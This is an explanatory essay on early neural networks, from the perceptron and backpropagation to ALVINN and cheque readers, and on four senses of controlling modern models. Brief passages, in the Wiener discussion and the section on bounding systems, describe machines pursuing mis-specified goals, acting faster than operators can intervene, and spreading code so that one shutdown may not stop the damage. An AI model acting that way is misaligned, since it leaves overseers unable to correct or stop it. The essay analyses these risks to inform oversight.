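# Early neural-network research and the controllability of modern deep learning

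## What were early neural networks, and what does it mean to control one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating elements with adjustable connections between them. Its makers give it examples rather than writing out rules for its task, and a training procedure alters the strength of the connections until the outputs come close to what the makers wanted. The idea dates from the 1940s, when the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a model of how neurons in the brain might work together.

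The language models behind today's chatbots and coding tools are neural networks trained with backpropagation, a method that came into wide use after 1986. Some people infer that modern systems should be easy to control, since the method is forty years old and researchers have studied it closely. Others infer the opposite, because the early networks already behaved in ways their makers could not fully explain or direct. Controllability here means how far people can make a system do what they intend. Judging these inferences requires knowing what the early networks were and what "control" might mean for a large collection of numbers.

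### Units, weights, layers and loss

The basic element of a network is the unit, a rough imitation of a nerve cell. In *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, Geoffrey Hinton (1992) describes how a unit works in two stages. It first multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed function to this total to get its output, or activity. In the simplest case, the output is proportional to the total. A threshold unit's output switches between two values, and a sigmoid unit's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the total x grows, following 1/(1 + e^−x).

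Units usually sit in layers. The input layer holds the raw data and the output layer holds the answer. One or more layers sit between them, and these are called hidden because the task does not specify what their units should do. Hinton's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, one for each small patch of the image, nine hidden units, and ten output units, one per digit. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 256 × 9 + 9 × 10 = 2,394 weights, which hold everything it has learned.

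Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For an image of a 3, the third output should be high and the other nine low. Take the difference between each actual output y and its desired value d, square it, add up the squares and halve the sum:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Researchers in the 1980s called this quantity the error. The usual word now is loss.

### From the perceptron to backpropagation

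Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) described a machine that learned to sort patterns. A grid of sensory units, each on or off, fed a set of association units through random connections. An association unit fired when its total input reached a threshold, and the association units together drove the response units, which gave the answer. Learning affected only this last stage. Association units that were active during a response gained influence over it, and in some versions an experimenter could raise or lower that influence as a kind of reward or punishment. Rosenblatt was trying to explain brains more than to build products, and later wrote that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" (Rosenblatt, 1962). Rosenblatt also acknowledged the machine's limits in the 1958 paper. A perceptron could learn to name the colour of whatever stood on the left, but "Name the object left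 of the square" was generally too hard for it, because the answer depends on a relation between two things.

A simpler limit became famous. No choice of weights can make an output unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, fire when exactly one input is on and stay off otherwise. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b, and the unit fires when the weighted total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. Each input alone must set it off, so a and b must each be greater than t. Since t is not negative, a + b is then also greater than t, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to such limits in a 1969 book, and funding for the field dried up for a time, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

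One extra unit that pushes the output down when both inputs are on solves the problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams use this case in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* to show why hidden units matter. A person can wire in such a unit by hand, but it was hard to find a procedure by which a network could learn it from examples.

Interest revived in the 1980s, partly through a different kind of network. The physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, connected on–off units to one another in both directions and used them as a memory. He calculated the connection weights directly from the patterns to be remembered, rather than training them by trial and error. Two units that tend to be in the same state across those patterns get a positive connection, and two that tend to differ get a negative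 one. Each unit then keeps updating itself according to its inputs. Every update either lowers a quantity that Hopfield called the energy, by analogy with magnets, or leaves it unchanged, so the network moves from its starting pattern to a nearby low point. These low points are the memories, so a network started with part of a bibliographic reference should settle on the whole reference.

In Hopfield's tests with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of trials from random starting points ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, which the method also stores. About 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning" that nobody had stored. When Hopfield started the network from a damaged pattern with up to five of the 30 units wrong, it reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time. With twelve wrong, it did so about 20% of the time. Recall also broke down once the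 number of stored patterns passed roughly 0.15 times the number of units.

The answer to the hidden-unit problem became widely known four years later, when *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that a network could learn useful hidden units through backpropagation. Hinton credits Paul Werbos with devising the calculation around 1974, and control engineers had used closely related methods since the 1950s. The 1986 paper added demonstrations that persuaded people.

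The best-known example concerns two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has-aunt", and had to name the right relative. The trees contain 104 such facts. The researchers trained the network on 100 of them, passing through the set 1,500 times, and it then answered the remaining four correctly. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as English or as a grandparent. Yet of the six hidden units that received the person's name, one learned to separate English from Italian people, another tracked the person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

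"Early" here means the period from the perceptron of 1958 to the late 1990s. From the mid-1990s, several American banks used neural networks to read the handwritten digits on cheques. But according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, many researchers thought that dense networks with many layers were out of reach, and that changed only in the 2000s. The cut-off is a little arbitrary, but it separates small networks, each built for one task, from what followed.

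### One training step by hand

Training uses two procedures that people often conflate. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly uses this result to change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The smallest network that shows both has one input x, one hidden unit with output h = w1·x, and one output y = w2·h. Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, and let the target be 1.

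The first step is to run the network forward, which gives a hidden value of h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and an output of y = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The loss is ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

Now work backward from the output:

- The loss changes with y at the rate y − target = −0.5. The minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss.
- For w2, multiply by what came in along that connection: −0.5 × h = −0.25.
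- To pass the signal back to the hidden unit, multiply by the weight that joins it to the output: −0.5 × w2 = −0.5.
- For w1, multiply that result by what came in along the first connection: −0.5 × x = −0.5.

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the step size (here 0.1) times the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. So w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and w2 from 1 to 1.025. The new output is 1.025 × 0.55 ≈ 0.564, and the loss falls from 0.125 to about 0.095. A second step lowers it to about 0.071.

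With sigmoid units, the calculation includes one more factor at each unit, y(1 − y), for the slope of the curve. With several units in a layer, each hidden unit adds up the signals passed back from all the units it feeds. The calculation is otherwise the same. The big advantage of backpropagation is that it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass per image. For the digit reader, nudging each weight separately to see how the loss changes would take 2,394 trials per image.

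In the tiny network, any pair of weights whose product is 1 brings the loss to zero, so the loss alone does not determine which pair training finds. From the starting point above, repeated steps settle near w1 = 0.83 and w2 = 1.20. Swapping the two starting weights swaps the final weights, which gives a second network that behaves identically but has different weights. Gradient descent also does not guarantee the best possible solution in general, because it can stop at a point where every small change increases the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this, but reported that in practice networks very rarely got stuck at a poor solution, and that adding a few extra connections usually fixed the problem.

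### Where a network keeps what it knows

The obvious way for a neural network to store knowledge is to give each item its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the alternative, a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items. The paper illustrates this with an example about apes and onions.

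Suppose a network represents each animal with two active units, one shared by all apes and one specific to chimpanzees, gorillas or gibbons. These units feed an output that means "likes onions", and every weight starts at 0. We first train the network that chimpanzees like onions, using a target of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The two active weights rise to 0.5 each, so the output for chimpanzees becomes 1. The output for gorillas also rises, from 0 to 0.5, even though we haven't trained the network on gorillas. We then train it that gibbons do not like onions, which lowers the ape weight to 0.25 and the gibbon weight to −0.25. The output for gorillas falls to 0.25, which is sensible, since liking onions now looks more specific to chimpanzees. However, the output for chimpanzees also falls, from 1 to 0.75.

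| What the network has learned | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees like onions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gibbons do not | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Sharing weights lets the network generalise, but it also lets new learning disturb what was learned before. Hinton and colleagues noted that the effect that helps the network generalise is harmful when items are unrelated, and is then called interference. They also pointed out that nobody can locate a particular memory, because every connection helps to store many patterns. Rosenblatt had reached much the same conclusion in 1958. Removing some of a perceptron's association units would not erase any single thing it had learned, but would make it slightly worse at everything.

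### Three modern terms

Today's large models differ from the early ones in how developers train them and in what people use them for.

Pretraining is a large first stage of training in which a model learns to predict parts of its data, such as the next word of a text. It needs no human labels because the right answers are already in the data.

In post-training, developers train a pretrained model further, using examples or rewards, to turn it into an assistant or an agent. They try to instil particular behaviours at this stage, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

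An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a sequence of actions, each of which affects the input it receives next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight".

### Four senses of control

People who disagree about whether neural networks are controllable are often talking about different things. At least four deserve separate names.

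Steering by inputs means getting the output one wants by choosing the input and leaving the weights unchanged. The input is the prompt for a chatbot and the starting pattern for a Hopfield network. Hopfield's percentages are in effect an early measurement of steering. It was reliable when the starting pattern was close to a stored memory, poor when it was far from one, and occasionally led to a state that nobody intended. Control theorists use a much stricter notion, formal controllability, which requires that suitable inputs can take a system from any starting state to any target.

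Shaping by training means changing the weights. This method succeeded in 1986 and is still the main way developers give a model its character. Its weakness is that developers specify the model's behaviour on examples, but changing the weights also affects its behaviour on everything else. The psychologist Jay McClelland gives an example in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024). A language model that wrongly predicts the end of "John likes coffee with cream and honey" may learn to make "sugar" less likely in general, when it should have learned that John has unusual taste. The model needs many more sentences to sort out which of the small weight changes were right.

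Inspection means looking at a network's weights and internal activity to find out what it is doing, and preferably what it will do next. The family-tree network is somewhat encouraging, but it was tiny, and its makers knew what to look for because they had drawn up the family trees themselves. They had also shrunk every weight slightly after each change to make the result easier to read. In the same year, Hinton and colleagues warned that even a person who sets every connection by hand may have only an "illusory" understanding of the network if its behavior comes from the whole pattern of influences acting together.

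Bounding a system in use means limiting what its outputs can bring about, or stopping it, through measures such as restricted permissions, human sign-off and an off switch. These measures don't require any understanding of the weights, but they do require that someone can step in before the harm happens. Agents make that harder because they act with more autonomy, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's account of the report. Hinton and Hopfield have both warned about the dangers of unchecked AI, and Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) adds that neural networks now often write code for other computers, so shutting down one machine may not stop the damage.

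A system can be under firm control in one of these senses and in none of the others. Suppose a bank in 1996 buys a cheque reader as a sealed box, with the weights fixed in a chip. The bank can bound the reader very tightly, because it outputs only digits, a clerk checks every large sum, and anybody can unplug it. But the bank does not choose the inputs, because its customers write the cheques. If the reader keeps misreading crossed sevens, the bank can neither retrain it nor open it to find out why. Now suppose the manufacturer publishes the weights. Every buyer can then retrain the reader and study its insides, but the manufacturer can no longer switch off the copies.

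Evidence about one sense of control therefore settles little about another. Researchers could interpret six hidden units in 1986, but that is no reason to think anyone can stop an agent in 2026. Likewise, the failure of an overloaded Hopfield network to recall a memory does not show that post-training must fail. The early findings on steering, shaping, inspection and bounding need to be checked separately to see which still hold for networks with hundreds of millions of times as many weights as Hinton's digit reader.

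## Did early researchers study how to keep networks under control?

They did, but the people who warned about learning machines and the people who built neural networks mostly worked separately. The best-known warnings, from 1950 and 1960, were about programmed machines. Engineers began serious work on controlling networks only after backpropagation became popular, in projects involving vans, robot arms, aircraft and bank cheques.

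### Warnings about learning machines

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, since writing an adult mind by hand might take sixty programmers fifty years. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing noted that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the information reaching the machine could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher would also need a language.

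Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. So a teacher might be able to shape a machine's behaviour even when inspecting the machine didn't explain it. Observing the machine's behaviour would not necessarily make up for the teacher's ignorance of its workings. Turing had written a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

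The child machine was a program for a digital computer, and the 1950 warning was not about neural networks in particular. Turing had also thought about brain-like machines. kube-dojo's *The Imitation Game* dates the idea to a 1948 report, unpublished until 1968, which compared the cortex to an "unorganized machine" that could be educated through rewards and punishments.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they built. But if a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, it may do damage before they know to switch it off. Wiener compared these operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they no longer receive signals from those muscles about their position.

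Wiener's other worry was that a machine might be given the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned strategy from war games might earn a winning score with a strategy that destroyed the country, if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that where nobody can step in quickly, people need to be certain that the machine's purpose is what they actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

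Wiener's example of a learning machine was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel replied in *Science* four months later that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, still complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

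The checkers program gives both Samuel and Wiener some support. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looked several moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of features. Learning could adjust the weights, but Samuel fixed the sign of the main one so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. He noted that with that sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving its pieces away. The purpose came from the programmer, as Samuel insisted, but Wiener's point also held, because one wrong sign would have produced a machine that improved steadily at the wrong game.

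Neither man was arguing about neural networks. Samuel distinguished his method sharply from what he called the "Neural-Net Approach", in which rewards and punishments train a randomly connected net, and he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off. His rebuttal is therefore a weaker guide to networks. He could say that nothing came out of the machine that had not been put in, because he had given it a list of features to weigh. A network with hidden units forms its own features from examples, so its makers put in whatever the examples contain, including things they have not noticed.

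### A van that learned to steer

In the late 1980s, a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevrolet van around the campus of Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) lists 1,217 inputs to the network: a 30 × 32 camera image, an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder, and one unit indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, for a total of about 36,600 weights. Forty-five of the outputs represented steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one.

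Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. After 40 passes through these pictures, it came within two steps of the right direction on about 90% of new simulated pictures. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. Training had taken half an hour, while colleagues had spent many months writing systems by hand to reach a similar level.

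Pomerleau considered it a strength that the data, not the programmer, decided which features of the image mattered. The features that the hidden units learned depended on the training roads. When all the roads had the same width, units came to respond to whole roads in particular positions, but when the widths varied, they responded to one edge of the road. The van's steering hardly depended on its range finder, which was there to detect obstacles. When Pomerleau fed the network a constant range image with no obstacles in it, the driving did not get noticeably worse.

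A network trained on simulated roads with gentle bends handled sharp ones poorly, and simulating multi-lane highways would have been very laborious. So in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained the network on live camera images while a person drove, using the person's steering as the target.

This created a new problem because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data contains no examples of getting back there. Once the network is driving, a small error takes the van to a position that was absent from training, where the network has no good basis for its next action. Such errors can grow over a long series of actions. Pomerleau had already warned in 1989 that the network needed examples of recovery as well as accurate driving.

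The remedy was to create the missing examples with software, which shifted each camera image sideways, seven steps to the left and seven to the right, as if the van had been up to 1.75 metres off its actual line. The software moved nearby parts of the scene further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and it corrected the steering target to match. Each image now provided 15 training examples, 14 of them for positions the van had never been in. Suppose the road is straight and the van appears to be half a metre too far to the right. If it should be back in the centre 7 metres ahead, roughly the rule in the 1989 system, it must turn left along a circle with a radius of (7² + 0.5²) / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 49 metres.

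On a long straight road, the network could also "forget" how to take curves. So Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time. Ten of those replaced were the scenes the network already handled best. The other five were chosen at random, so that the driver's occasional mistakes would not pile up in the store. The new network had just 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs. It learned a road in about five minutes and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

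Pomerleau succeeded in shaping the network by training because he could work out in advance which situations were missing and calculate the right answer for each. The van's position across the road is a single number, so a few shifted images were enough to cover the missing situations.

### Shortcuts, and the story about the tanks

A network can also get the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and Pomerleau guarded against one way this could happen in ALVINN. Besides a steering direction, ALVINN output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one of its inputs was the answer for the previous image. That answer rarely changes between images, so the network could have copied the input to the output without using the current image. Early in training, Pomerleau set that input at random, which made copying useless.

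A much more famous example is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US Army has a network trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It classifies every test photograph correctly but fails in the field. Someone then notices that the photographer took the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Gwern Branwen collected many versions of this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the weather and what was in the pictures, and Branwen could not trace any of them to a report of the experiment. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled asking, at a talk on research of this kind, whether the weather might explain the results. The story may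 have begun when people retold his question as a finding.

The story should therefore not count as evidence about early networks. But the weakness it illustrates is real, and ALVINN's trouble with sharp bends is a documented case of a network learning the peculiarities of its training pictures.

### Networks inside control loops

Control engineers wanted to know that a system would stay stable, as well as perform well in a test. In *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990) simulated control loops that included neural networks. They used one network to learn how the plant (the system being controlled) responds, then used what it had learned to work out the control input.

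In one of their examples, the plant's next output is an unknown function f of its last two outputs, plus the control input u. The engineer wants the output y to follow a well-behaved reference model that responds smoothly to a command r. The network's estimate of f is N, so the controller subtracts N and puts the desired behaviour in its place:

u(k) = −N + 0.6y(k) + 0.2y(k−1) + r(k)

Let e be the gap between the actual and the desired output. Some algebra gives

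e(k+1) = 0.6e(k) + 0.2e(k−1) + (f − N)

If the network is perfect, the last term is zero and the gap shrinks toward zero. A gap of 1 at two steps in a row becomes 0.8, then 0.68, and so on. If the network is imperfect but never wrong by more than ε, the gap eventually shrinks to at most about ε / (1 − 0.6 − 0.2), or 5ε.

All of this depends on the network's error never exceeding ε. When Narendra and Parthasarathy switched the controller on before the network had learned f, and updated both only once every ten steps, the output grew without limit. It stayed bounded when they trained the network beforehand or updated it at every step. In another simulation, the output followed its target more and more closely while the swings in the control input grew without limit. In a physical system, someone watching only the output would not have noticed the problem until a motor or valve reached the end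 of its range.

Narendra and Parthasarathy acknowledged that they had assumed a great deal, including that the plant had bounded outputs for the inputs in question and that a suitable controller existed. They noted that engineers had few ways to check such assumptions for nonlinear systems, and that gradient descent with large steps could itself make a loop unstable. Rules for adjusting the weights with guaranteed stability did not yet exist.

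Others soon worked on this gap. *Modelling, identification and stable adaptive control of continuous-time nonlinear dynamical systems* (1992) is an early example from the American Control Conference. The usual tool was an idea of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov: find a quantity that can never be negative, and show that it must fall whenever the system is too far from where it should be. Hopfield's energy did similar work for his memory networks. For a network that learns while it controls something, the quantity combines the tracking error e with the distance d between the network's current weights and the best possible ones:

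V = ½e² + d² / (2γ)

Here γ is the speed of learning. Suppose that the error would shrink at a rate κ if the network were perfect, and that even the best weights leave an inaccuracy of up to ε. Nobody knows the best weights, but the designer can choose a learning rule that makes the terms containing them cancel out. What remains is

rate of change of V ≤ −κe² + ε|e|

The right-hand side is negative whenever the error is larger than ε/κ, so V must fall until the error is back inside that band. The weights can still drift while the error is inside the band. Designers prevent this by capping the weights or adding a term that pulls them back towards zero.

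*Multilayer Neural-Net Robot Controller with Guaranteed Tracking Performance* (Lewis, Yeşildirek and Liu, 1996) proves that a robot arm will stay within a certain distance of its planned path, and that the network's weights will stay within limits, even though the network starts out untrained and learns while controlling the arm. The proof covers every moment of every run that meets its assumptions, so its guarantee is much stronger than any test could support.

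However, the assumptions are demanding. The arm must obey the known form of equation for rigid links moved by motors, though the exact numbers may be unknown. The network must be able to approximate the unknown part closely enough wherever the arm may go. The best weights and any outside disturbances must be smaller than known bounds. The proof also doesn't show that the planned path is a good one. An arm told to move through the place where a person is standing will follow that path accurately, so the proof doesn't answer Wiener's question about the purpose.

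### Flight tests, safety rules and cheques

NASA tried networks of this type in a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s, hoping that a network could learn in flight to compensate for damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System Project* (John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a test in which the control system froze one of the two moving tail surfaces to imitate a failure. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network.

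With the network on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But it also tended to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. A stability proof that takes the pilot's commands as given does not rule out this rocking, because those commands also depend on how the aircraft moves. However, the network only added corrections to a more conventional controller, and the pilot could switch back to the aircraft's ordinary control system.

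Safety specialists had meanwhile begun to ask what evidence would justify using a network where errors could hurt people. Paulo Lisboa's *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), a survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found networks already in routine use in cancer screening and in fire detection for office blocks. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) was more critical. It found no analytical method for certifying a network, and reported that networks were therefore typically limited to giving advice in safety-critical work.

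Kurd and Kelly proposed four requirements:

- The network has learned the intended function correctly.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

For a fire detector with a few sensors, an engineer can write a test for each of these requirements. The last one assumes that someone can list the hazardous outputs, which is easy when the output is an alarm that is either on or off. Some researchers also tried to extract readable rules from a network's weights.

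Banks found a more economical way to deal with networks they couldn't fully trust, which was to reject uncertain readings. A cheque reader gives each reading a confidence score, and a clerk handles any cheque whose score is too low. The right cut-off depends on the costs. If a clerk's time costs 5 cents per cheque and a misread cheque costs $5, the bank should accept the machine's reading only when the chance of error is below 0.05 / 5, or 1%.

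LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and colleagues described such a system in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). On 646 business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. They considered a system good enough for commercial use even if it rejected 49% of cheques, as long as it read 50% correctly and misread only 1%.

### What depended on small networks and narrow tasks

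These systems had few, simple outputs, such as a steering direction, an amount of money or a correction to a control surface. Most ran with frozen weights, so the network in use was the same one that people had tested. The adaptive controllers kept learning, so they needed stability proofs or strict limits. Nearly all the systems had a fallback, such as a clerk, a driver or an older control system.

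One safeguard depended on the network being small. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau gave ALVINN 960 extra outputs and trained it both to steer and to reproduce the camera image from its few hidden units. These units could represent only the kinds of road in the training set, so a poor copy meant that the road was unfamiliar. On a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane road turned into a two-lane street, the error in the copy and the error in steering had a correlation of 0.92.

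The system used this signal to slow the van when the road looked unfamiliar and to choose between networks trained on different roads. It could also detect when none of them was suitable. With this method, the van drove itself on roads with one, two and four lanes at up to 30 miles per hour. But Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the networks' small number of hidden units and narrow training. A larger network with broader training might reproduce an unfamiliar scene quite well and still steer badly, without triggering the warning.

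The other safeguards depended less on the number of weights than on the task. A short list of possible outputs makes it easier to limit what a system of any size can do. It helps much less when the output is text, because text can be advice, a contract or a working computer program. Frozen weights keep the network the same, but a test on 646 cheques is informative because future cheques will look much like the ones tested.

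A fallback works only if there is time to use it, as Wiener had argued. A clerk can look at a rejected cheque hours later, and a person on foot could have kept up with the van in 1989, but a pilot has only seconds. The stability proofs need an error that an instrument can measure and an equation for the thing being controlled, and a robot arm provides both. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a request in plain English ought to turn out, so such a proof would have no measured error to keep within bounds.

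## What do today's models inherit from the networks of the 1980s?

The safeguards around ALVINN and the cheque readers suited small networks with narrow tasks. The method used to train those networks, backpropagation followed by gradient descent, applied more widely, and developers still use it.

Besides the training method, today's models inherit two features from the networks of the 1980s. They store what they learn as distributed representations, with each item spread over many units. Developers also specify what they want mainly through examples and scores, so nobody writes down the rules the model follows.

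### What has changed

Most language models are now transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. An operation called attention then passes information between the tokens. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write its output at position t as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

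y(t) = Σ m(t, s) · v(s)

Here v(s) is what the token at position s contributes, and m(t, s) is the share of v(s) used at position t. After training, the digit-recognition networks of the 1980s combined their inputs in the same proportions for every image. A transformer's weights are also fixed after training, but it uses them to compute new shares for every text.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used the word "bank" to illustrate a limit of his own network. Because "bank" is ambiguous, a network would need the rest of the sentence to work out its meaning, and Hinton expected that to take something "far more complex" than his simulations. Today's models use attention to draw on the surrounding words. Suppose a model processing "bank" in "river bank" gives "river" a relevance score of 2 and "bank" itself a score of 0. Standard attention raises e to the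 power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives shares of e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 for "river" and 0.12 for "bank". In "savings bank", the first word contributes different numbers, so "bank" ends up with a different representation.

The training objective has changed too. The digit readers learned from labelled images, whereas a language model does most of its learning in pretraining. Pretraining has an early precedent. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, dates the first very deep network based on self-supervised pretraining to 1991.

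The biggest change is in size, measured by the number of parameters. Parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts, which are the weights and the units' thresholds. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), by Yann LeCun and colleagues, described an early digit reader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the size of its Kimi K2 in 2025.

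| | Digit reader, 1989 | Kimi K2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | about 1 trillion (32 billion in use for any one token) |
| Training data | 7,291 images | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Arithmetic operations in training | about 6 × 10¹⁰ | about 3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is an estimate that assumes the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. On these figures, Kimi K2 has about 100 million times as many parameters as the digit reader, and its training took over 40 trillion times as much arithmetic.

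### Which gains came from method, and which need scale

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network to see how much 33 years of research could improve it. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on his laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he substituted shrunken pictures from a later collection. LeCun's network had misread 102 of 2,007 test images, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. He then added modern techniques one after another without making the network bigger.

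| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 87 |
| With a modern form of gradient descent as well | 72 |
| With training images shifted by up to one pixel as well | 43 |
| With dropout and simpler units as well | 32 |
| All of the above, with 50,000 training images | 24 |

The new loss function removed every error on the training images but did not help with new ones, because the network had memorised its training set. Two of the later changes made memorising harder. Shifting the images gave the network more variety to learn from and removed more errors than any other step. Dropout switches units off at random during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

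More data helped even without new methods. Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network made only 54 errors after training on 50,000 images instead of 7,291. He then ran out of easy improvements. A transformer of about the same size did worse than the 1989 design, and he noted that several well-known later inventions matter only in much larger networks, where they keep training stable. He concluded that further progress would have needed a bigger network and therefore more computing power.

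With the network's size fixed, better methods removed about 60% of the errors. This figure comes from one easy task, so it does not carry over to language. The better methods made the digit reader more accurate without widening what it could do, since it still had only ten possible outputs. A system that writes programs or follows instructions needs a different task and a far larger network, and most of today's control problems arise in systems of that kind.

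### Was the family-tree network a language model?

Hinton claims that today's large language models share more than a training method with the networks of the 1980s. The abstract of his June 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol describes them as descendants of "a tiny language model from 1985". That model is the family-tree network, which learned to complete facts such as who Colin's aunts were.

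Hinton's network was tiny, with only 576 connections. It had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each group fed its own six hidden units. Those 12 hidden units fed a second layer of 12, which fed a third layer of six. The third layer fed 24 output units, one per person. Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights, holding back only four of the 104 facts for testing. One run got all four right, and the other got three.

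Still, the result was informative. In each test question, the person named had appeared during training only with other answers, so a method that simply associated inputs with outputs would have favoured the wrong relative. The network had to use features such as generation and branch of the family.

None of the six hidden units for people encoded a person's sex, which people would consider a basic feature. Hinton's explanation was that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female whoever's aunt she is. One of the hidden units for relationships did encode sex. He expected that a relationship such as "spouse" would have led the network to encode the first person's sex too. The network's representation of the families therefore depended on the questions in its training set.

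This network is arguably an ancestor of today's language models because of how it handled words. It received each name as an arbitrary code, learned to convert that code into a set of features, and combined the features to predict the missing name. Language models also start by converting each token into a learned list of numbers. João Batalha, who annotated the paper for the website Fermat's Library, credits it with anticipating both this idea and the idea that words with similar meanings should have similar representations.

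The case is weaker for next-word prediction. Every "sentence" had three terms, and the researchers made up all of them. In 1986 Hinton described the task as completing propositions. He would have preferred a network that could fill in any one of the three terms, but settled for the last because a larger network would have learned more slowly. By 2012 his online course presented the same network in a lecture called *Learning to predict the next word*. The description is accurate, but it suggests more foresight on his part than the original paper does.

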